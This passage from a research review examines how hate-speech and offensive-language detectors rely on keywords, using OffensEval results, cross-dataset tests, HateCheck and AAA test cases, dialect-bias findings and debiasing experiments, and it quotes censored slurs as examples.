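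Caselli and colleagues repeated the experiment with their 861-word dictionary, which they had not built from the contest's tweets. It scored 0.722, so Duluth's result doesn't depend on choosing words from the training data.

The 2020 contest added other languages, including Danish. The Danish system in *Smatgrisene at SemEval-2020 Task 12* (Henrichsen and Rathje, 2020) flagged any post that matched one of three sets of words: words from the training posts, swear words from recorded conversations among 24 women, and terms of abuse from a survey of teenagers and older people. It scored 0.759 and shared 14th place among 39 teams.

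| Test posts and labels | System | Guessing | Word list | Neural network | List's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLID, offensive or not | Duluth | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 76% |
| OLID, offensive or not | Caselli's dictionary | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 74% |
| Same tweets, abusive or not | Caselli's dictionary | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 78% |
| Danish posts, offensive or not | All three sets | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 85% |
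| Danish posts, offensive or not | The two fixed lists | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 78% |

The shares and the guessing score for abuse labels are this report's own calculations. In every row except the third, the neural network is the contest winner. The third row uses a BERT model that Caselli and colleagues trained.

With each part of the Danish system scored separately, the words taken from training posts scored 0.846 on those posts but only 0.700 on the test posts. The two fixed lists scored 0.731 and 0.736. Keywords learned from a dataset can thus include words that match its labels only by chance, a problem that a list compiled elsewhere avoids.

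The 78% in the third row is higher than the 36% calculated for AbuseEval above, which was for three labels and a different lexicon. With only two labels, a word list can get credit for finding abuse. Caselli's dictionary also matches a larger share of tweets. The 78% is imprecise because BERT's score varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.034. Moving that score one standard deviation either way gives a range of roughly 70% to 90% (own calculation).

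The dictionary accounted for about the same share of the gain when the labels changed from offensive to abusive, although both it and BERT scored lower. The dictionary's lower score is consistent with the weaker link between keywords and abuse labels. This doesn't mean that BERT gained more from context, because its lead over the dictionary also shrank.

Word lists do well in these contests partly because the organisers' definition counts any profanity as offensive, but annotators didn't always follow that definition. Pedersen found "No f***ing way he said this!" among the tweets labelled not offensive, and "Ouch!" among those labelled offensive.

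Caselli and colleagues estimated that a perfect dictionary, with every slur, profanity and spelling variant, would reach an F1 of 0.783 on offensive tweets, about three points above the contest winner. Their hand count of the test tweets gives a recall of 64%, which produces an F1 of about 0.78 only if precision is perfect. The estimate therefore appears to assume that no harmless tweet contains a listed word. Labels like the one Pedersen found rule out perfect precision, so the estimate is an upper limit.

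Simple rules also did well on a harder question, whether an offensive tweet was aimed at someone. Zampieri and colleagues report that the winning team on this question used a keyword filter whose list included hashtags and signs. The same team ranked only 76th at finding offensive tweets. *Identifying Offensive Posts and Targeted Offense from Twitter* (2019) describes another entry, which came eighth with what its creators called naive heuristics. They credited this result to biases in how the organisers collected the data. The test set had only 27 untargeted tweets, so the ranking could easily have been different.

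By 2020, word-based systems had fallen far behind in English. *Duluth at SemEval-2020 Task 12* (2020) describes a classifier trained on single words and pairs of words, which scored 0.77 against the winner's 0.92. That is still 70% of the winner's gain over guessing (own calculation). The organisers' report, *SemEval-2020 Task 12* (2020), ranks the classifier 77th and shows the top 59 teams within two hundredths of the winner. The low rank mostly reflects how many teams had started using similar neural networks.

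No audit from 2025 or 2026 seems to report a keyword-only score for the standard datasets. The nearest comparison is in *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* (2026), whose baseline weights individual words by how strongly they are linked to each label. On a merged dataset, the baseline's accuracy was 82.1%, fairly close to the 87.9% of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The gap was wider on a dataset with mostly implicit hate speech, 65.5% against 75.7%. The baseline uses the whole vocabulary, so it is unknown how much of its score comes from slurs and profanity.

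### How the mix of posts changes a score

A keyword and a label agree when a post with a keyword is abusive or offensive, or when a post without one is normal. If *a* is the share of test posts where they agree, then

accuracy = *a* × (accuracy where they agree) + (1 − *a*) × (accuracy where they disagree)

The keyword rule correctly labels every post in the first group and mislabels every post in the second, so its accuracy equals *a*. This accuracy is 89% for Founta, 84% for Davidson and 73% for AbuseEval, with abuse and offensive language merged (own calculation).

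Suppose that detector A relies heavily on keywords and detector B pays more attention to context. The accuracies below are invented.

| | Where keyword and label agree | Where they disagree | Test set with *a* = 90% | Test set with *a* = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 95% | 40% | 89.5% | 73.0% |
| Detector B | 88% | 75% | 86.7% | 82.8% |

Neither detector changes between the two test sets, but A scores more than 16 points lower on AbuseEval than on Founta. A scores higher than B whenever *a* is above about 83%. With these accuracies, a team would pick A if it tested on Founta and B if it tested on AbuseEval.

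Keyword dependence inflates a detector's test score. The score is accurate for the test posts, but it overstates how well the detector would classify posts where keywords and labels agree less often.

Harmless posts without keywords can dominate accuracy. The same formula works for recall, using only the abusive or offensive posts and the share of them that contain a keyword. Suppose a detector finds 95% of those with a keyword and 35% of those without. Its recall is 84% with Founta's mix, where 82% contain a keyword. The same detector's recall is 54% with AbuseEval's mix, where 32% do (own calculation).

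F1 isn't an exact weighted average, because it also depends on how many harmless posts the detector flags. Calculating it for a new mix means scaling the numbers of correct and incorrect decisions in each group, adding them up and computing F1 from the totals. Yin and Zubiaga found that training on AbuseEval helped BERT with posts that lacked keywords in the other two datasets, but the advantage didn't appear in their overall macro-F1 because posts with keywords dominated that score.

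An average can also hide low accuracy on other small groups. On the Civil Comments data, Ravuru and Srivastava's BERT model classified 92.6% of comments correctly on average but only 59.0% in the worst of 16 groups. They defined the groups by label and by the identity a comment mentioned, not by keywords.

The best English score in OffensEval rose from 0.83 in 2019 to 0.92 in 2020. The organisers credited a much larger training set called SOLID, which contains nine million tweets that four models labelled automatically. *SOLID* (2020) also separates easy offensive tweets from hard ones, and calls the hard ones an open challenge. Part of the rise may be due to a larger share of easy tweets in the 2020 test set, which would raise every system's score.

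Duluth's trained word-based classifiers improved from 0.68 to 0.77, as much as the winners did, so better neural networks probably don't explain most of the rise. The larger training set and easier test tweets could both have contributed, but the overall scores aren't enough to separate their effects.

### One classifier on six datasets

Wiegand and colleagues tested whether datasets with more explicit abuse produce higher scores. They merged the labels in each of six datasets into abusive and not abusive, and used FastText as the classifier for every dataset. FastText represents each word as a list of numbers and averages these lists to represent a post. The researchers divided each dataset into ten parts and tested on each part after training on the other nine.

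| Dataset | Source | Posts | Abusive | Abusive posts with a listed word | Macro-F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | Wikipedia | 312,737 | 9.6% | 76.9% | 88.2 |
| Founta | Twitter | 59,357 | 14.1% | 75.9% | 87.3 |
| Razavi | Various | 1,525 | 31.9% | 64.7% | 83.3 |
| Warner | Various | 3,438 | 14.3% | 51.3% | 71.8 |
| Waseem | Twitter | 16,165 | 35.3% | 44.4% | 80.5 |
| Kumar | Facebook | 15,000 | 58.1% | 32.7% | 70.4 |

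Without Waseem, the datasets rank in the same order by score as by the share of abusive posts that contain a listed word. One would expect this if explicit abuse is easier for classifiers to learn. But there are only six datasets, and they also differ in size, source and how common abuse is.

Detector scores were about nine points higher on Waseem than on Warner, even though fewer of Waseem's abusive posts contained a listed word. Wiegand and colleagues traced the higher score to how Waseem's creators chose the tweets. Many were about women in sport, especially female football commentators, and these tweets were often sexist. As a result, "commentator", "football", "announcer" and "sport" were among the ten words most strongly linked to abuse in Waseem. In Founta, all ten were slurs, swear words or insults.

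To see how much the topic words mattered, they went through the 100 words most strongly linked to abuse in the data and removed 25 that they judged unrelated to it. Macro-F1 fell from 80.5 to 74.7. When they instead removed the 17 terms that the dataset's creators had used to search for tweets, it fell to 76.3. In both cases, removing about 0.2% of the vocabulary noticeably lowered the score. They expected to find more such words further down the list, so the full effect is probably larger.

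They then ran the classifier on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, but a manual check found that at most 5% of the 500 were. At least 13 of every 14 flags were wrong (own calculation).

A classifier could also score well on the Waseem dataset by recognising how a few people wrote or what they usually wrote about. Two people wrote more than 70% of the sexist tweets, and one person wrote 99% of the racist ones.

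None of this involves slurs or profanity, so the keyword rule would miss it. A dataset can therefore have a low keyword baseline and still produce inflated scores. The Warner and Kumar datasets had similar problems with other words. In Warner, "Hollywood" was one of the best predictors of abuse because of an antisemitic stereotype about who controls the media. In Kumar, even common Arabic names were linked to abuse.

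### When a second dataset exposes the shortcut

Wiegand and colleagues recommend cross-dataset evaluation, because the biases they found should be mostly specific to one dataset. Their results for every pair of training and test datasets are below, with the in-dataset scores in bold.

| Trained on | Kaggle | Founta | Razavi | Warner | Waseem | Kumar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | **88.2** | 85.8 | 76.2 | 63.9 | 60.3 | 62.5 |
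| Founta | 84.7 | **87.3** | 70.1 | 66.1 | 64.8 | 61.3 |
| Razavi | 72.2 | 73.3 | **83.3** | 60.2 | 61.8 | 60.6 |
| Warner | 54.8 | 55.7 | 49.3 | **71.8** | 61.8 | 52.9 |
| Waseem | 61.2 | 60.9 | 53.0 | 61.7 | **80.5** | 55.2 |
| Kumar | 69.3 | 65.9 | 63.0 | 55.7 | 59.2 | **70.4** |

The test works well for the Waseem dataset. A classifier trained on it loses at least 18 points on every other dataset, none of which shares its focus on women in sport.

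Classifiers trained on Founta or Kaggle score about 85 on the other dataset, almost as high as on their own. Wiegand and colleagues conclude that bias doesn't heavily affect these two datasets. But about three quarters of the abusive posts in both contain a listed word, so a classifier that had learned mainly to recognise abusive words would transfer just as well. In the formula, both datasets may have a high *a*, and training on one and testing on the other does little to reveal a weakness on posts without a listed word.

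However, keyword presence alone probably can't explain a score of 85. In Razo and Kübler's random sample of the Kaggle data, 64% of abusive comments and 15% of the others contain a keyword. At those rates, the keyword rule would have a macro-F1 of only about 0.66 on Kaggle (own calculation). A trained classifier can do better by learning which words are the strongest signs of abuse, and it may also use other features that the two datasets share.

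*On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko, 2020) gives more evidence that a classifier trained on one dataset can detect explicit abuse well in another. They trained a classifier on Wikipedia comments from the same project as Kaggle's and tested it on four kinds of abuse from Founta and Waseem. It did best on Founta's "abusive" tweets, which contain most of that dataset's profanity, and worst on Waseem's sexist tweets. When they sorted the Wikipedia comments by topic, one topic consisted almost entirely of profanity and insults, and annotators had labelled 97% of its comments toxic. They point out that many definitions of online abuse include explicit abuse, while definitions of implicit abuse vary much more.

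The keyword rule is also a useful baseline for cross-dataset tests. The BERT scores below come from Yin and Zubiaga.

| Tested on | Keyword rule (own calculation) | BERT trained on another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Founta | 0.57 | 0.58 (AbuseEval), 0.63 (Davidson) |
| AbuseEval | 0.40 | 0.48 (Davidson), 0.54 (Founta) |
| Davidson | 0.32 | 0.47 (AbuseEval), 0.58 (Founta) |

On Founta, a BERT model trained on AbuseEval does barely better than a fixed word list with no training. Differences in label definitions hold BERT back, especially AbuseEval's much broader definition of "abuse". Still, a score of 0.58 on Founta is not good evidence that a detector has learned anything beyond keywords. The same score on Davidson is more impressive, because the presence of keywords predicts the labels so poorly there.

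Testing a detector on a second dataset reveals keyword dependence only if keywords don't reliably predict that dataset's labels, so it needs many harmless posts with keywords and many abusive posts without them. Davidson supplies the first kind and AbuseEval the second. Even then, a low score could be due to unfamiliar topics or different label definitions, so researchers have to report results separately for posts with and without keywords.

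## What do detectors get wrong when keywords and labels disagree?

A detector can miss an abusive or offensive post because it contains no keyword, or flag a harmless post because it contains one. Yin and Zubiaga compared these two errors on real tweets. HateCheck and AAA test detectors on posts that people wrote or altered so that keywords point to the wrong label.

### BERT on tweets with and without keywords

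Yin and Zubiaga split each dataset's test tweets into those with a keyword and those without. For each group, they compared the labels that their BERT models predicted (abuse, offensive or normal) with the true labels. The results are again averages over eight trained copies.

On all three datasets, BERT strongly tended to label tweets without a keyword as normal. This was usually correct, but it made BERT miss a lot of implicit abuse and implicit offensive language. It more often missed whichever of the two was rarer in the dataset as a whole, which was implicit abuse in Davidson and Founta and implicit offensive language in AbuseEval.

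BERT found explicit abuse much more easily than implicit abuse, but often labelled it as merely offensive. This happened most on Davidson, then Founta, then AbuseEval. Yin and Zubiaga attribute the mistake to keywords being more common in offensive language than in abuse. Class sizes may explain the order of the datasets just as well. Among tweets with a keyword, offensive ones outnumber abusive ones by about 14 to 1 in Davidson and 9 to 1 in Founta, while the two are about equally common in AbuseEval (own calculation). The mistake matters little to a platform that removes both kinds of post, but a lot to one that suspends accounts only for hate speech.

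BERT also flagged some harmless tweets, usually as offensive rather than abusive, because they contained a keyword. It made this mistake most often on Founta and only rarely on Davidson, where it recognised normal tweets about equally well with and without keywords.

### Are missed posts or false flags the bigger problem?

Overall, BERT was much more likely to miss an abusive or offensive tweet without a keyword than to flag a normal tweet with one. Yin and Zubiaga conclude that the absence of keywords misleads detectors more than their presence does.

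This compares error rates, but the number of errors also depends on how common each kind of post is. On the rough figures used earlier for Twitter as a whole, about 6.2% of all tweets are harmless but contain a swear word, and about 1.5% are abusive but contain none. If a detector missed 80% of those abusive tweets and flagged 30% of those harmless ones, then in 100,000 tweets it would miss about 1,200 and wrongly flag about 1,900 (own calculation, with invented error rates).

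On these figures, a detector makes more false flags than misses whenever its error rate on harmless swearing is more than about a quarter of its error rate on implicit abuse. So a detector can have a higher error rate on implicit abuse and still make more wrong decisions about harmless swearing on a platform.

### The effects of keyword dependence and intensity

Yin and Zubiaga found that high keyword dependence in training data makes detectors worse at recognising offensive posts without keywords and harmless posts that contain them. A detector trained on the Founta dataset, for example, does worse on both because it learns a strong link between keywords and offensive labels.

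Yin and Zubiaga found that keyword intensity has mixed effects. A keyword-intensive dataset gives a detector few posts without keywords to learn from. The Davidson model even labelled some normal tweets without keywords as offensive, which the other two models rarely did. But a keyword-intensive dataset can also contain many harmless posts with keywords. They argue that intensity helps a detector recognise these posts as harmless only if keyword dependence is low.

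The number of harmless examples can't fully explain the difference. Founta has more normal tweets with keywords than Davidson (5,517 against 3,992), and they make up nearly the same share of all tweets with keywords, 17% against 16% (own calculation). The datasets differ in the rest of their tweets. Most tweets in Founta have no keyword, and most of those are normal, so a detector can do well by treating any keyword as a sign of offence. In Davidson almost every tweet has a keyword, so the detector has to learn which words and contexts matter. This fits Yin and Zubiaga's account.

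Another possible explanation for the Davidson result is that the only Hatebase terms in many of its harmless tweets are everyday words, such as "bird". BERT could recognise such tweets easily and still misjudge harmless uses of real slurs. Repeating the analysis without everyday words in the lexicon would help separate the two explanations.

The condition about low dependence is also hard to test with three datasets. Only Davidson is extremely keyword-intensive, and its chi-squared is low largely for that reason. The experiment has no dataset with both high intensity and high dependence to compare it with. Davidson's results for implicit posts are even less certain, because the whole dataset has only 49 abusive or offensive tweets without a keyword, only some of which can be in the test set.

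### Testing BERT on a different dataset

Yin and Zubiaga tested each model on the other datasets and got the macro-F1 scores below. Scores for training and testing on the same dataset are in bold.

| Tested on | Davidson model | Founta model | AbuseEval model | Model trained on the two other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | **0.752** | 0.582 | 0.466 | 0.577 |
| Founta | 0.633 | **0.738** | 0.582 | 0.640 |
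| AbuseEval | 0.477 | 0.544 | **0.634** | 0.571 |

The Davidson model's score falls the most, from 0.752 on its own test set to 0.477 on AbuseEval. A model trained on AbuseEval itself scores only 0.634 there, so about 0.118 of the 0.275 drop reflects AbuseEval being a harder test, and the other 0.157 comes from training on Davidson instead (own calculation).

Keywords probably account for some of that loss, because most of AbuseEval's tweets contain no keyword and the Davidson model's training data included hardly any tweets like that. AbuseEval's broader definition of abuse must account for some of it too. If the Davidson model labels an insult to an individual as offensive, that label fits the definition it was trained on.

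The results for each type of post are more informative than the averages:

- Normal tweets without keywords were the easiest type to recognise in every dataset.
- Explicit offensive language, which was easy within a dataset, became about as hard as harmless keyword use. The link between keywords and the offensive label therefore seems to differ somewhat from one dataset to another.
- The Davidson and Founta models did best on each other's tweets with keywords, both harmless and offensive.
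- On Founta's implicit offensive language, the Davidson model did better than the AbuseEval model.

The last result is surprising, because Davidson has only 27 examples of implicit offensive language. Yin and Zubiaga attribute it to the dataset's low keyword dependence. But this model also tends to call harmless keyword-free tweets offensive, and a detector that flags more keyword-free tweets will catch more of the offensive ones.

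Training on two datasets together raised the score on AbuseEval from 0.544 for the better single dataset to 0.571. The gain was mainly in the abuse class. Combining datasets made almost no difference on the other two.

These results come from one model design and three Twitter datasets that differ in size, sampling and labels as well as in keywords. Yin and Zubiaga advise readers to focus on the general pattern and not rely on the exact scores. Their "implicit" posts also include blunt insults missing from the lexicon. A cleaner experiment would use one dataset and vary only the share of harmless posts that contain keywords.

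### HateCheck: the same word in hateful and harmless sentences

Researchers can also write their own test posts, which lets them control exactly how the posts differ. HateCheck, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2021, contains 29 functional tests. Each is a set of short English test cases that checks one ability, such as recognising hate expressed through a slur. Röttger's team chose the tests by reviewing earlier research and interviewing people from civil society organisations, and had annotators check the cases.

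Several tests concern keywords, using hateful sentences that contain slurs or profanity and harmless sentences that contain profanity, reclaimed slurs or words that merely look like slurs. Sabadin and colleagues pair some of the cases to show the contrast.

| Word | Hateful case | Harmless case |
|---|---|---|
| "queer" | "That's only natural for a queer like you." | "We fought hard for queer rights." |
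| "f***ing" | "What is it with you f***ing women?" | "That's a great f***ing idea." |

A detector that looks only for the word has to get one case in each pair wrong.

Röttger's team tested two neural networks trained on hate speech data and two commercial moderation services. All four classified most harmless uses of reclaimed slurs as hateful. Their accuracy on these cases ranged from about 18% to 40%, below the 50% expected from random guessing, and the commercial services scored lowest. All four were almost perfect on harmless profanity.

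Sabadin and colleagues think the reason is that harmless swearing is common in training data and reclaimed slurs are rare. That is plausible, but the tests also differ in difficulty. Praise for an idea is obviously not hate speech, even with a swear word in it. HateCheck also tests only for hate, while Yin and Zubiaga's BERT had to decide whether a tweet was offensive as well. A detector can correctly label swearing as not hateful and still wrongly label it offensive, so the near-perfect scores don't contradict the false flags on Founta.

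Sabadin and colleagues also ran a plain word list on HateCheck. They used HurtLex, a lexicon of offensive words, with its most common everyday words removed. It flagged 53% of the harmless cases that resemble hate and missed 61% of the hateful statements that contain no slur, profanity or explicit insult. Its accuracy averaged 43% across the two groups, which is worse than guessing. Putting the common words back reduced the misses to 46% but raised the false flags to 70%.

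A toxicity classifier based on the neural network XLM-RoBERTa did little better, flagging 52% of the harmless cases and missing 42% of the implicit hate. Individual annotators averaged 99% on the same cases, partly because Röttger's team kept only cases on which most annotators agreed. Current moderation models built on language models do better overall but still flag many of the harmless cases. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston have ties to a company that develops a different kind of detector, so they have an interest in these results, but they published their code and each system's outputs.

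HateCheck can show that a detector has a weakness, but not how often that weakness causes errors on a real platform. The cases are short, and many come from templates with the name of a group filled in. An accuracy of 18% on reclaimed slurs therefore doesn't mean that a service wrongly flags 82% of the reclaimed slurs people actually post. The cases are also fixed, so they can miss shortcuts specific to a detector's training dataset.

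### AAA: quoted abuse and misleading hashtags

*AAA* (Adversarial Attacks against Abuse) addresses this last problem by generating test posts from the detector's own training and test data (Calabrese, Bevilacqua and colleagues, 2021). Two of its tests measure false positives.

The first puts an abusive post in quotation marks inside a sentence that doesn't endorse it, for example by adding "Bigotry in action" after the quotation. To make the results realistic, the team took the surrounding sentences from real tweets. They began with about 925,000 English tweets containing quotation marks, picked five suitable ones by hand, and used a language model to find similar tweets. Three annotators reviewed the 9,000 closest matches and rejected any sentence that could be read as agreeing with some quotation. This left 317 templates, and a fourth annotator approved 99.4% of them.

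The second test adds misleading words to harmless posts. The team trains a simple classifier on the detector's training data and takes the 100 words that most strongly predict abuse. It removes any that are in HurtLex, then adds one to five of the remaining words to each harmless post as hashtags. For example, it adds "#black #transgender" to the end of a tweet about favourites on a television show.

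The tool also has tests for missed abuse and combines all the results into a single score.

| Training data and model | Abusive posts flagged | Harmless posts recognised | Quoted abuse recognised as harmless | Harmless posts with added words recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, support vector machine | 92.4% | 88.7% | 9.7% | 51.8% |
| Davidson, BERT | 97.0% | 89.5% | 4.1% | 41.5% |
| Waseem, support vector machine | 54.5% | 95.0% | 51.9% | 59.5% |
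| Waseem, BERT | 69.0% | 91.6% | 35.2% | 60.3% |

On Davidson's ordinary test tweets, BERT had an F1 of 95.8%. Flagging every tweet would already score about 83% (own calculation), because Calabrese and colleagues merged hate speech and offensive language into one class and averaged F1 in a way that makes it equal to accuracy here. BERT learned more than to flag everything, since it recognised almost 90% of the harmless tweets, even though nearly all of them contain a keyword by Yin and Zubiaga's count. But it recognised only 4.1% of the quoted posts as harmless.

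BERT flagged 97.0% of the abusive tweets on their own and 95.9% when someone quoted them in disapproval, so the surrounding sentence made almost no difference. The same is true on the Waseem dataset, where the rate fell only from 69.0% to 64.8%. The support vector machine looks better on Waseem's quoted posts mainly because it missed nearly half of the abusive posts even when they weren't quoted.

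The 4.1% needs two caveats. Calabrese and colleagues replaced all punctuation with spaces before training, so the detectors probably had only the surrounding words, not the quotation marks, to identify a quotation. The correct label is also debatable on Davidson. Most of its "abusive" posts in this experiment are tweets that annotators considered offensive but not hateful, often because of their wording, and some annotators would find the same words offensive inside a quotation. Critically quoting Waseem's sexist and racist tweets is more clearly harmless, but BERT still flagged about two thirds of these quotations.

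BERT's score for recognising Davidson's harmless tweets fell from 89.5% to 41.5% when the words were added. This drop may somewhat overstate BERT's errors, because some of the altered tweets may no longer be harmless. When annotators checked 100 altered posts from Waseem, they all agreed that 87 were still harmless. Most of the other 13 involved "feminazi", which HurtLex doesn't list. The team reports no such check for Davidson. Its most predictive words probably include many slurs and swear words, and any spelling missing from HurtLex could end up in a supposedly harmless post.

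Calabrese and colleagues also tested a version of BERT trained to rely less on 25 words for groups of people, such as "gay" and "black". It did worse than ordinary BERT on both kinds of false positive, scoring 1.2% and 26.9% on Davidson. When they added only those 25 words to Waseem's harmless posts, it did slightly better than ordinary BERT (57% against 50%). They suspect the training shifted the detector's reliance from these words to others.

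Detectors can pass a fixed test such as HateCheck and fail the equivalent one in AAA. The BERT model trained on Waseem recognised 92% of HateCheck's quotations of hate speech as harmless, but about 35% of the quotations AAA made from Waseem's own tweets. The model had probably learned the kinds of sexism and racism in Waseem, and so didn't recognise much of HateCheck's hate speech as abusive, whether quoted or not. It could then label the quotations correctly without identifying them as quotations.

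### African American English and Standard American English

Detectors wrongly flag some people who use keywords more often than others. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a classifier on each of five Twitter datasets and compared how often it flagged tweets in African American English (AAE) and Standard American English. The classifiers were logistic regressions, which add up a weight for each word or short phrase.

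The tweets came from a collection of 59.2 million with known locations. Its creators had combined the locations with census data to learn which words were typical of neighbourhoods with different racial make-ups. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber kept users whose tweets averaged at least 80% language associated with Black or with white Americans. This left 1.1 million tweets in the first group and 14.5 million in the second. They drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 tweets from each group and averaged the results.

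| Training dataset | Label | AAE tweets | Standard American English tweets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Davidson | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta | Hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Founta | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

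The classifiers gave nearly every negative label more often to AAE tweets than to the comparison tweets. The one clear exception was the racism label in the Waseem and Hovy dataset, where the racist training examples are mostly anti-Muslim and the classifier rarely applied the label to either group.

Part of the gap could arise because the two groups use different words. "N*gga" appears in about 2.25% of the AAE tweets and 0.15% of the others, and "b*tch" appears in 1.7% of the AAE tweets and 0.5% of the others. The team therefore repeated the comparison using only tweets that contained one of these words.

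The gaps between AAE and other tweets mostly shrank. For tweets containing "n*gga", the Davidson classifier chose "hate speech" for 58% of AAE tweets and 65% of the others, and "offensive" for 42% and 35%. The Founta classifier labeled over 90% of the tweets in both groups hateful. Adding up the labels, both classifiers flagged about 99% of tweets containing the word in both groups (own calculation), which left almost no room for a difference between dialects. Flagging the word at the same rate still affects AAE tweets more, because the word is 15 times as common in them.

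The Davidson classifier labelled almost every tweet containing "b*tch" offensive. The Founta classifier also flagged almost all of them, but it labelled 7.4% of the African American English (AAE) tweets hateful, compared with 2.7% of the others. Since all these tweets contained the same word, something else in them, such as another keyword or a harmless feature of the dialect, must have led to the more serious label.

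These two words explain only a small part of the overall gap. The Davidson classifier flagged 22.2% of AAE tweets as hateful or offensive and 8.4% of the others, a difference of 13.8 points. The words would account for only 3.3 of those points even if the classifier flagged every tweet with either word and no tweet contained both. Without those tweets, the rates would still be about 19% and 8% (own calculation). Other swear words may explain much of the remainder, but the experiment can't separate their effect from that of grammar and spelling.

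A bigger limitation is that nobody labelled the tweets, so the percentages are not false-positive rates. If one group's tweets were more offensive, even a perfect detector would flag them more often. The method for identifying dialect may also have relied on some of the words that the classifiers associate with abuse, and it doesn't establish who wrote a tweet.

Other evidence reduces some of these doubts. In Sap and colleagues' annotation experiment, people called fewer AAE tweets offensive when they knew the dialect. Sabadin and colleagues report that the same team found classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets by self-identified African Americans as offensive. The gap therefore doesn't seem to come only from guessing race from words.

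### Newer evidence on reclaimed slurs

In more recent studies, members of the affected groups first judge what the posts mean. *SLAyiNG* (2025) introduces a dataset of harmless examples of queer slang, so any flag is a false positive. A simple classifier trained on Wikipedia comments flagged 7.8% of the examples as toxic. HateBERT, a version of BERT for abusive language chosen because it detects implicit hate well, flagged 31.2%.

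Examples with reclaimed slurs got the highest toxicity scores, as did examples with some other slang. The team suspects that the classifiers treat "c*nt", for example, as a misogynistic insult, when in queer slang it can mean "excellent". We can't tell from these examples how much real abuse the simple classifier misses, so its lower rate doesn't make it the better detector.

Chance and colleagues asked their community annotators whether they would want a post reported as hate speech, first assuming that the writer belonged to the group and then assuming that the writer did not. They compared the share who said yes with the post's score for identity attacks from Perspective, a Google service that scores text for toxicity.

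For the n-word, Perspective's scores differed from those the annotators wanted by an average of 0.42 if the writer was Black and 0.14 if not, on a scale from 0 to 1. All 100 posts with the word scored at least 0.40, including one about being drunk with friends. For the b-word, which is now common in mainstream speech, the corresponding differences were only 0.18 and 0.22. For the f-word, they were 0.31 and 0.30, and one of the largest disagreements was over a post about smoking 20 cigarettes at once, because the word also means "cigarette" in British English.

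The comparison assumes that Perspective's scores should match the share of annotators who object, and the six to nine people who judged each post disagreed a lot, so the exact differences are uncertain. But a minimum score of 0.40 for any post with a particular word doesn't depend on the annotators. Perspective is now being retired, and Chance and Chang found that the language models replacing it also do worst on the n-word.

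Detectors can mistake harmless language for abuse even when slurs are not the main issue. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2021 study of prominent American drag queens on Twitter. A toxicity-scoring service rated a significant number of their accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. The researchers attributed this partly to "mock impoliteness", the playful insults that drag queens exchange, which help them cope with hostility.

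Nearly all of this evidence is about English. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends HateCheck to ten more languages but leaves out the tests for reclaimed slurs and for words that look like slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalents. So passing every test in the suite doesn't show that a detector can handle a reclaimed slur.

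## Can better data or training reduce the dependence?

Researchers have changed how detectors learn from existing datasets and built new datasets in which keywords predict the label less reliably. Both approaches can reduce errors, but detectors that make fewer false flags often miss more abuse, and vice versa. Many of the experiments also cover only words for groups of people, such as "Muslim", and not slurs or profanity.

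### Training alongside a keyword-only model

Zhou and colleagues tried to stop a detector from learning what a word list could already tell it. They trained RoBERTa on the Founta dataset together with a simple model that only counted profanity, and combined the two models' predictions:

p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) × log b)

Here p is RoBERTa's prediction, b is the keyword-only model's prediction, and g(x) is the learned weight given to the keyword-only model for post x. Softmax rescales the results so the probabilities add up to 1. An extra penalty discourages weights so small that the keyword-only model has almost no effect.

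Suppose the keyword-only model gives a tweet with a swear word a 95% chance of being toxic, RoBERTa gives it 50%, and g(x) is 1. The combined prediction is 95%. If the label is "toxic", the prediction is nearly right, so training changes RoBERTa very little. If the label is "not toxic", the prediction is badly wrong, and training pushes RoBERTa to use something else in the tweet that explains the label. After training, the team discarded the keyword-only model and used RoBERTa alone.

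The false-positive rate on harmless tweets with profanity fell from 64.7% to 43.7%, but accuracy on all test tweets also fell, from 94.2% to 89.7%. A second version, whose keyword-only model also counted slurs and identity terms, had nearly the same results (44.6% false positives and 90.4% accuracy).

There is much less evidence about slurs. The first version still flagged 85.7% of harmless tweets containing a slur or similar term, the same as ordinary RoBERTa, and the second flagged 71.4%. The published averages are consistent with a test set of only 14 such tweets. If so, the improvement is two tweets (own calculation).

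On Davidson, the second version wrongly flagged harmless swearing more often than ordinary RoBERTa did, with a false-positive rate of 72.7% against 63.6%. These rates fit 8 and 7 errors among 11 tweets (own calculation), so the difference means little. Very few of Davidson's normal tweets contain profanity from a hand-sorted list, which supports the suspicion that many keywords in the normal tweets are everyday Hatebase terms.

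### Why the fall in accuracy is ambiguous

Most of the second version's drop in accuracy came from tweets with profanity. The test set has 3,236 of these tweets, and about 6% should be harmless if the share is the same as in the whole dataset.

| Test tweets with profanity (own estimates) | Ordinary RoBERTa | Trained with the keyword-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless tweets flagged | about 125 | about 85 |
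| Toxic tweets missed | about 40 | about 460 |

If the labels are right, this is a bad trade, because the detector misses about ten more toxic tweets for every false flag it avoids. But "toxic" here includes everything Founta's annotators called abusive, and their definition mentions profanity. If they labelled "I'm so f***ing tired" (an invented example) as abusive, a detector that learns not to flag it loses accuracy, even though many moderators would want that decision.

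Zhou and colleagues found labels in the test set that look like this kind of mistake. In one tweet labeled toxic, the writer says only that they are annoying enough to "p*ss myself off". They warn that scores on this test set are not fully reliable, because a model can score higher by copying the annotators' biases.

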